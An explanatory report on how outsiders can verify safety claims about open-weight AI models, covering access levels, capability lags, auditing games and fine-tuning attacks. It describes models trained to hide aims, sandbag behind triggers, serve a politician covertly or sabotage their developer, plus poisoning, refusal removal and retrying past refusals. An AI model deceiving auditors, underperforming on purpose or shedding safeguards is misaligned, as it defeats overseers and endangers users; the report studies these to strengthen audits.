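# Open-weight AI developers and safety verification: the case for taking part and the trade-offs of openness

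## What is an open-weight model, and what is safety verification?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through an app or over the internet. Both kinds of developer make claims about how safe their models are, and governments, researchers and customers often want to check those claims. Safety verification means gathering evidence that lets someone other than the developer check them.

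Anyone can inspect published weights without the developer's permission. Once others have downloaded copies, the developer cannot withdraw the model, fix every copy or see how people use it. Most of the debate stems from these two facts.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. The code is fairly short, and the model's behaviour comes from its weights (also called parameters). These are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts step by step until the predictions are good. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles out the weights among a model's components because they hold the result of this training and whoever has them can reuse the model for other purposes.

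A model's weights are stored as files. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. At one byte per weight, they take up 1.1 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard disk, but running a model of that size at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical letters so that it writes in the hospital's style. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer requests it used to refuse. The result is a modified copy, called a derivative, which its maker can also publish.

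Other companies usually use closed models through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends text to the developer's computers and gets the model's output back, while the weights stay on those computers. The developer can therefore log requests, block some of them, replace the model quickly or close a customer's account.

This arrangement affects safeguards, which are measures against harmful use. Developers train some safeguards into the model, mainly by teaching it to decline dangerous requests. They also screen inputs and outputs with smaller models called classifiers, monitor accounts, and ban abusers. These last three measures work only while the developer controls access to the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced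 models, points out that nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. A company that hosts a published model can add its own filters, but a user who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

Refusals trained into a model are carried in its weights, but they are weak protection because further training often reverses them easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, mostly those that involved reverse engineering. The testers got past these refusals by trying again a few times, with no further training needed.

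The loss of control is permanent, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot withdraw weights it has already published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Publishing weights also limits repairs. A company can fix a flaw in a model it hosts for all users at once, but a fix for published weights reaches only those who choose to install it.

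### Degrees of openness

Developers can share more or less of a model than its weights, and on stricter or looser terms. The main steps are these.

| Step | What others get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API only | The model's outputs, on the developer's terms | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Gated download | The weights, after the developer accepts a form or an application | Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Open weights | The weights, for anyone, under a licence | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
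| Fully open | Weights, training data, training code and documentation | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |

Gating a download only controls who gets the weights first. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week a copy was circulating on public file-sharing networks. A gated download to many people therefore carries nearly as much risk as an open one.

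Licences vary too. Ergo's lets users run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, commercially or otherwise, as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. Other licences forbid commercial use. Such terms matter to companies with lawyers but do much less to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

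People often call all of these models "open source", which is mostly wrong. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't have to release all of the data itself, a concession that some open-source advocates disliked. Most well-known downloadable models don't meet this definition because their developers keep the training code and the details of the data private.

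Tse and colleagues accept this and call such models open-weight. They wrote their framework jointly at Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They also say that the Open Source Initiative's definition treats openness as a spectrum. That description better fits the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into classes, than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which a system either meets or does not.

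### Who publishes weights, and how far behind they are

The Chinese companies Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi (MiMo) publish many of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Mistral, in France, has long been the best-known European developer. Developers in the United States include Meta (Muse Glimmer), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google DeepMind (Gemma) and, more recently, Amazon (Ergo). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the Olmo models, which are fully open.

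An open-weight developer often releases the weights of only some of its models. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, as a closed product. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but sells others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. A company may well have good commercial reasons for doing this, but it means that outsiders can't always examine the weights of the developer's best model.

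Researchers usually measure in months how far open-weight models trail closed ones, by finding the date when closed models were at the same level as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made this comparison in May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

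The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch recomputes the scores many times on resampled data, and an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of those runs. If Epoch instead requires the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the gap is six months.

There are other reasons to think the real gap is wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models, so those models never enter the comparison. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post whose contributors run a private benchmark called WeirdML, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applied to Epoch's figure, that would give seven or eight months, though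 the correction is rough because it comes from a different set of tests. The post also notes that testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and that a badly hosted copy scores lower than it should, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

AISI's July 2026 study measured something narrower, the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The first part was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation and cryptography, with five attempts at each. Their difficulty ranged from a level suited to a technically minded beginner to one suited to someone with ten years in the field. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. The second part used simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and work through by itself. One was a corporate network of about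 20 machines that takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older.

AISI's range is therefore four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks and the networks had no defenders. It also declined to project the trend. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and no open-weight model in the study had matched them.

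Newer estimates of the gap still differ. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the successor model, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch's tasks differ from AISI's, so the two results do not show that the gap has grown.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability with a third index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grew because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Much of the disagreement between published lags comes from choices such as whether to measure on release day, on a later day or as an average over months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions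 are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a forecast that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months as their developers lose access to chips.

So the measured lag is between two and seven months, depending on the task and the method, and the known biases mostly suggest the upper half of that range. AISI treats the lag as roughly the time defenders have to prepare before an ability that first appears in a guarded, closed model becomes available without the guards. The lag does not make current open-weight models harmless. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

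### What verification checks

The idea of verifying claims about AI, rather than trusting the people who make them, owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and several dozen co-authors. Companies had by then published many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had little way to tell whether anyone acted on them. Brundage and colleagues asked developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. They proposed three kinds of tools: institutional ones, such as outside audits and rewards for people who find flaws; software ones, such as logs and methods for interpreting a model's inner workings; and hardware ones, such as precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

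Verification overlaps with evaluation and auditing. An evaluation tests a model and produces a result, such as the number of steps GLM-5.2 completed in a simulated attack. An audit examines a developer's records and procedures, and whether staff follow those procedures. Verification starts with a claim and may use either to check it. Many people, including Tse and colleagues, use these terms loosely and also speak of auditing a model.

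An evaluation run only by the developer is not verification, even when the weights are public. Amazon reported that Ergo scored 65.4 on FMR-Bench, its internal test of software engineering, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download Ergo, but an outsider would also need the test to repeat that measurement. Amazon's results on public coding benchmarks are easier to check.

Safety claims are harder to verify than coding scores. For example, nobody can check a developer's claim that its model does not help a novice make a biological weapon without knowing who counts as a novice, what the help is measured against and which version of the model is meant. A checkable version might be that people without laboratory training who use the model as released do no better on a defined set of relevant tasks than similar people with only internet access.

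The developer then needs evidence. It can give the model written tests of hazardous knowledge, ask biologists to try to get dangerous answers from it, and run a controlled trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not. A checker, perhaps a government institute or a university group, then repeats the written tests, reads the trial's protocol and raw results, and tries ways of questioning the model that the developer did not think of. If the results hold up, the claim is better supported but still not proven, because failed attempts to get help from the model cannot rule out that a cleverer attempt would succeed.

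The example so far concerns what the model can do, which is a property of the model. Whether the model has hidden aims, so that it behaves well under test and differently elsewhere, is also a property of the model, but it is harder to establish from the model's answers alone. Public weights are a real advantage for checking properties, because the checker can run as many tests as its resources allow and look inside the model, whereas a closed developer might offer only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. The drawback is that, as derivatives spread, findings about the model "as released" cover less and less of what people use.

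Now suppose the developer also says it removed technical papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data. This is a claim about how the model was made, as are claims about how much computing power went into training or which tests the developer ran. The weights don't include a list of the training texts. A checker could test whether the model lacks the knowledge in those papers. If it does, that is consistent with the claim, but confirming the claim requires the data or trustworthy records of it. A fully open release can include these, but an open-weight release usually doesn't.

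A third kind of claim is about commitments. The developer may have promised to finish the novice trial before any release, and to keep the weights private if the group with the model did markedly better. To check that, an outsider needs to know when the trial ended, what it found and who decided to go ahead. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Meta released its most advanced models with open weights but published no assessment of them against its own safety framework, which did not require it to publish one. Anybody could download those models and test them for dangerous abilities, but they had no way to find out whether Meta had followed its framework before the release.

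## What can outsiders check when the weights are public?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study it more closely than most outside testers can study a closed one. But they learn little from the weights about how the developer made the model or what the developer knew before releasing it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides access into levels that make this distinction clear.

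### Levels of access

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test scores and examples of failure |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Faster searches for failures |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the freedom to fine-tune | Stronger attacks, study of the model's inner workings, tests of modified copies |
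| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results, help from employees | Checks on how the developer made and tested the model |

An evaluator with black-box access can prove that a failure exists by producing an example, but can't prove that a failure never happens, because nobody can try every input and the result depends on which ones the evaluator thought of. The evaluator also tests the whole product rather than the model alone. If a hosted chatbot refuses a question about explosives, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If someone stole the weights, they would get the model without the filter.

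Partial access, such as seeing a model's output probabilities, helps evaluators search for attacks. If an evaluator sees the probability of a harmful answer rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, they know the attack is closer to working, even though the model still refuses.

With the weights, the evaluator can calculate which change to an input would push the model hardest towards a forbidden answer. Researchers used open-weight models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are both closed. The evaluator can also read the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Transcripts can supply examples of a chatbot tailoring its answers to the user's politics, but a lack of examples proves little. Casper and colleagues point out that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative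 or liberal, that would be much better evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers this way.

The other large gain is that evaluators can fine-tune the model to look for dangerous abilities it has learned not to show. This matters most for open-weight models, since any user can do the same.

Even complete white-box access includes none of the material in the last row of the table.

Black-box testing is still necessary when the weights are public. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include it, because a system's outputs are direct evidence of how it behaves in use. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company that adds its own instructions and filters. Studying the weights alone doesn't cover the hosted product, so someone has to test it separately.

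### Repeating a test

Published weights are a fixed file, so researchers can rerun each other's tests on the same model, even years later. Two groups can confirm that they have the same file by comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents).

Outsiders can lose access to a hosted model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. That was good for users, but outsiders can no longer test the withdrawn version. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way because its weights are public, so anyone can still check a claim about it.

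A hosted model's terms of use can forbid safety testing. They commonly prohibit bypassing safeguards, which is much of what safety testers do. Developers sometimes make exceptions for researchers, but a researcher without one risks losing their account partway through a study. A licence may still restrict some uses of downloaded weights, but the developer can't end an experiment by cutting off access.

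The same weights can produce different scores depending on the settings, software and hardware. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) left out a noughts-and-crosses test for two of its models because many runs timed out and the results differed between machines. To make a study repeatable, researchers therefore need to publish their test code and settings along with the name of the model.

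### Auditing games

Having access to a model doesn't guarantee that outsiders will find its flaws. Researchers test how well they can do so with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, looks for it. Because the organisers know the flaw, they can tell whether a given kind of access helped.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known auditing game. The researchers trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the automatic graders that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not. The successful teams used conversational tricks, searches of the training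 data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often label.

The winning teams also had the training data, which an open-weight release normally leaves out, so this is weaker evidence for publishing weights than it looks. Anthropic later replayed the game with AI agents as the auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and a setup that pooled many agents' findings found it in 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had developed its agents on the same game, so those rates may overstate their ability. Neither version of the game shows how a team with the weights but no data would have done.

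Taylor and colleagues' game, run mainly by AISI, comes closer to that situation. It concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A red team of three or four people prepared five models from open-weight Llama and Mistral models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the input contained a hidden trigger. Oak's trigger was two-space indentation in the description of its tools, and with the usual four spaces it did badly on hacking tasks. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden switches into Greek, to mislead the investigators.

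The blue team, which investigated the models, had the weights and 160 person-hours. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only one fit to deploy. The team had used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations, and these detected one of the sandbagging models. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

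The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. This technique exposed Cedar and helped to clear one honest model, but the team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks. It also dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two out of five.

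Training also raised the scores of some honest models, so a jump in performance doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. But an evaluator who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the score after training without that proof. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance planted with a trigger may be easier to remove than underperformance that a model develops by itself. They had only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team.

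Later games used AI auditors, which can repeat the same game many times without remembering the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They used different training methods to produce 56 models, each trained not to reveal its planted behaviour. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. This tool used a second model to write many plain-text openings, outside the chat format, for the target model to continue.

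Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by three or four points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. In one test, sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 8 runs out of 16, up from 1, compared with 15 for each of two text-based tools.

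Sheshadri and colleagues class the best-performing tool as black-box because it handles only text. But many commercial APIs accept only chat messages, while someone with the weights can always give the model plain text. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the value of public weights than it first seems.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when looking inside a model adds anything to questioning it. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to break a safety policy based on how closely they were being watched. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some falsely and some not at all. An AI auditor saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool. When they were false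 or missing, tools that calculate how strongly each part of the input influenced the decision raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and the other tools did not reliably improve it.

The benefit also depends on the kind of flaw hidden in the model. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three white-box tools helped an auditing agent find planted racial biases, but one of them made the agent worse at finding planted age biases. All these flaws are artificial, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool that finds behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may not find behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

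An evaluator who has the weights can retrain the model and sample from it in any way, which is for now the best-supported advantage of having them. Reading the model's internals sometimes helps, but it isn't reliable enough to rule out hidden aims.

### What the weights leave hidden

The training data is the largest gap in what outsiders can check, because nobody can reconstruct the full dataset from the weights. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages it has memorised, which proves that those passages were in the data, but passages they can't extract may also have been there.

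A release also usually contains only the model the developer decided to publish. Developers save many checkpoints, copies of the model at earlier points in training, and they often train several candidates and discard most of them. If two earlier versions tried to deceive their testers and a third did not, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the third version may have learned to pass the test. Outsiders can't tell which from the published weights alone.

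Outsiders can run their own safety tests on public weights, but they can't find out what results the developer left unpublished. A developer could run ten tests and publish only the four best results without saying anything false. Outsiders also can't find out whether the developer tuned the model to the tests it expected others to use.

Planted behaviour is the hardest case, because someone has taken care to hide it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to secretly serve one politician. If a user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. The loyalty showed in about 70% of test conversations with such users. With other users, the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

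Lamerton and Roger then applied five manual techniques and an automated auditor. None of these revealed the loyalty unless the auditors already knew which politician to ask about, and even then no manual technique worked more than 17% of the time. All the methods were black-box, so searching the model's activations might have worked better.

Reading the training data worked where questioning had failed. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random training conversations by how worrying they looked. It picked out planted ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it made more mistakes at that level. A real attacker might need far less, since earlier research they cite found that around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. A random sample of 100 texts from a full training set would almost certainly miss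 those documents. An auditor would need to search the data much more thoroughly, which is impossible with only the weights.

A fully open model has a clear advantage when researchers want to trace an error to its source. Suppose Olmo 3 gives a user the wrong dose for a common medicine. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool searches the training data for long runs of words from the model's answer and shows the documents that contain them. If the wrong dose appears word for word on a web page in the data, researchers know where to start looking. They can look for other pages from the same site, remove them, retrain a small model and see whether the error disappears. A matching page doesn't prove that the model learned the dose there, since it may have picked up the same error from differently worded texts. If only the weights were public, researchers could establish that the error exists, how often it occurs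 and perhaps which parts of the network produce it, but they would have to guess at its source.

Open data also lets people find problems before they appear in any model's behavior. Casper and colleagues (2024) describe how researchers found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, that earlier users of widely used public datasets had overlooked.

### Closed models and access before release

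Closed developers can reply that they can also give outsiders deep access, and Casper and colleagues list several ways to do so without letting the weights leave the company. A research API can let evaluators run calculations on the weights and activations without copying them. Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises, under confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors. The nuclear industry has long accepted comparable visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has over 300 inspectors visiting its sites. A closed developer can also let evaluators see its training data and internal test results and talk to its staff, which is access that published weights alone don't provide.

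Some of this already happens. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, with some of the safeguards around the models switched off. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own pre-release audit in a blind game. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two normal ones. This game was easier than AISI's because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

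An even stronger objection is that outside scrutiny of published weights comes too late to affect their release. If a university group found, a month after a release, that a few hours of fine-tuning turned a model into a competent guide to making a toxin, the developer could correct or withdraw a hosted model. With public weights, it could only warn people and be more careful next time. Outside scrutiny still informs users and later releases, but its timing is a serious weakness in the claim that openness takes care of verification.

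An open-weight developer can remedy this the same way a closed developer can, by giving chosen evaluators the weights and the relevant records before release.

A weakness of access by invitation is that the developer picks the evaluators and sets the limits. Casper and colleagues think that developers have strong incentives to keep access narrow unless the law requires more. In January 2024 they found that the known outside audits of closed models had involved black-box access and limited documentation. Everyone else has to trust the evaluator's report, whereas a rival group can check a report on published weights for itself. Invited testing before release and open testing afterwards serve different purposes, and an open-weight model can have both.

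### How much safety research relies on open weights

Nobody seems to have counted what share of alignment and interpretability research uses open-weight models. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most academic work on evaluating AI had historically used models whose weights, data and methods were all open. Tse and colleagues note that some of this research needs direct access to a model's weights and internal patterns, which ordinary APIs don't provide. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

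The auditing games give a rough idea of how much auditing research relies on open weights. AISI's game, AuditBench, Pando and the secret-loyalty study all used modified versions of open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, Google or Alibaba, even though Anthropic staff worked on at least two of these studies. Marks and colleagues ran their game inside Anthropic, which later released an open-source replication of the game's model so that others could study it. If every developer stopped publishing weights, outsiders could keep using the models they already have but would need a company's permission to look inside newer ones.

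Most of this work uses small or older models. The Pando models had two billion weights, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. Few universities can afford to retrain a model with a trillion weights, even if the weights are free to download, so publishing the strongest models helps academic research less than it might appear to.

### The Columbia Convening

The broadest case for openness comes from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part, after a smaller group had spent six weeks preparing. In the proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) conclude that openness can make AI safer through independent scrutiny, protective measures that many people build and adapt, and oversight from a wider range of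 cultures.

This conclusion is the considered view of people who mostly work on open AI, including staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, and not the result of an experiment. The series of meetings began alongside a 2023 open letter that had already called openness "an antidote not a poison", so the conclusion was unsurprising.

The claim that public weights allow more scrutiny holds up best. Outsiders can test more and repeat each other's tests, but the auditing games showed that they can still miss a well-hidden flaw.

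Shared protective measures help people who want to use them. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can inspect its safety filter, adapt it to medical language and be sure that no supplier will suddenly change it. But someone who wants to do harm will leave the filter out. François and colleagues compare the situation to open-source security tools, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA considers more useful to defenders than to attackers. CISA's judgement rests partly on the fact that attackers can get such tools anyway, which may not be true of an expensive AI model that only a few companies can train.

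Open weights let people adapt a model to a neglected language, but François and colleagues report a shortage of multilingual safety tests and too little involvement of the communities most exposed to harm. A group in Nairobi could fine-tune a model in Swahili and have no good way to test whether the result is safe in that language.

They also define openness as transparent weights, tools that work together, and public governance. A company that publishes only its weights has supplied just the first of these, so it can't apply the convening's conclusion to its release.

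## Do safety findings still hold after others modify the model?

A safety test of an open-weight model covers the file that the developer published, but people also run modified copies. They fine-tune the model for legal work, compress it to fit on a laptop, merge it with other models, or alter it so that it hardly ever refuses. Tse and colleagues ask developers to analyse, before release, the likely range of variants instead of a single system.

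Some findings carry over to derivatives better than others. A model may refuse to give advice on growing a dangerous virus, but a derivative may give it anyway. A finding that the model lacks this knowledge is more likely to hold, because someone would have to train the knowledge into the derivative, which is usually harder than removing a refusal. Much of the research is therefore about whether a safeguard has removed an ability or only hidden it, and how much work it takes to restore the ability.

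Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. A firm could weaken them by accident and then publish its modified model, and users might assume that the original developer's safety results still applied.

### Worst-case capability

Evaluators can make the problem precise by setting a budget. Let S(m) be the score that a modified copy m gets on some test of dangerous ability, and let c(m) be the cost of making that copy, including computing power, data and expert time. The worst-case capability at budget B is then:

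W(B) = the highest S(m) among all modifications m with c(m) ≤ B

An ordinary test measures the released model without modification. Because leaving the model unchanged costs nothing, the test's score can't exceed W(B), but it may be far lower. An evaluator who fine-tunes the model in twenty different ways and reports the highest score has a better estimate of W(B), but it is still a lower bound, because another method might score higher.

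The fine-tuning budget matters as much as the score. If a model scores 10% as released, 60% after $500 of fine-tuning and 65% after $1 million, its safeguards protect against almost nobody. Another model might go from 10% to only 12% after $500 and also reach 65% after $1 million. It would be much safer than the first if amateurs modified it, but no safer if a government did.

There is little point in setting the attacker's budget, B, high enough to train a comparable model from scratch, since such an attacker wouldn't need the release. The answer for a given budget may also change over time, because computing gets cheaper and fine-tuning methods improve while the published file stays in circulation.

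Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how far ordinary tests can fall short. They applied eight methods of "unlearning", which train a finished model to lose chosen knowledge, to Llama 3 8B. The methods targeted biology with some relevance to weapons, which the researchers tested with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 70%, and the most successful unlearning method lowered this to 26%. The best attack that only changed the input raised the score to 28%, so an evaluator limited to such attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack that altered the model itself brought the score back to 66%.

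The fine-tuning attacks in this study used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. With most of the eight methods, a single step recovered over 25 percentage points.

Che and colleagues saved versions of the models at several stages of unlearning, for a total of 65. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of five input attacks. AISI also supplied private input attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 models. So fine-tuning is useful for closed models too, because it gives a cautious estimate of what a clever user might one day get out of them by prompting. However, all 65 models derived from one fairly small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

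### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI define the safety gap as the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They measured it in two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

Their measure multiplies the share of dangerous requests that the model answers by its accuracy on WMDP. A model that refuses every dangerous request scores zero, whatever its accuracy. If it answers them all but can only guess on WMDP, it scores about 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right.

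Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. Without safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy barely changed. The safeguards had reduced how often the models answered without removing their knowledge.

The gap grew with model size in both families. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests, their combined scores would be 0.52 and 0.81, whereas most of the original models scored below 0.05. A developer that tested only the released models would have seen roughly flat scores and missed the increase.

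The gap grows mainly because larger models know more, and refusals hide that knowledge however much they know. The pattern is therefore likely to hold in other model families, though two are not enough to prove it. The size of the gap is less certain, because the knowledge questions are harmless multiple-choice items, and a model that picks the right answer from four may still give poor practical advice. Some ways of removing safeguards also made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although this loss shrank in larger models and another method avoided it.

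### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b is the most thorough published attempt by a developer to estimate W(B) before a release. The study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could collect specialised data and fine-tune gpt-oss extensively, but could not build a model of similar quality from scratch.

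OpenAI then acted as the attacker, using the same training software as for its own reasoning models. It trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering the model's general abilities. It also trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It did not train for self-improvement, the third danger its safety policy tracks, because gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and a little more training would probably not change that.

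For biology, the training covered web research, expert knowledge and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI compared the resulting model with human experts where it had scores for them, with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI chose o3 because it had already judged that model to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A fine-tuned gpt-oss weaker than o3 should therefore also be below High.

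| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (things experts know but rarely write down) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon free response (long answers about biological threats) | Worse | Within noise of all three |
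| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model beat the human experts on the long-answer questions, where the experts scored only about 20%, but did worse than them at finding errors in procedures. When gpt-oss had neither this training nor a web browser, at least one other open-weight model usually matched or nearly matched it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more automated tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was among those who commented on the study.

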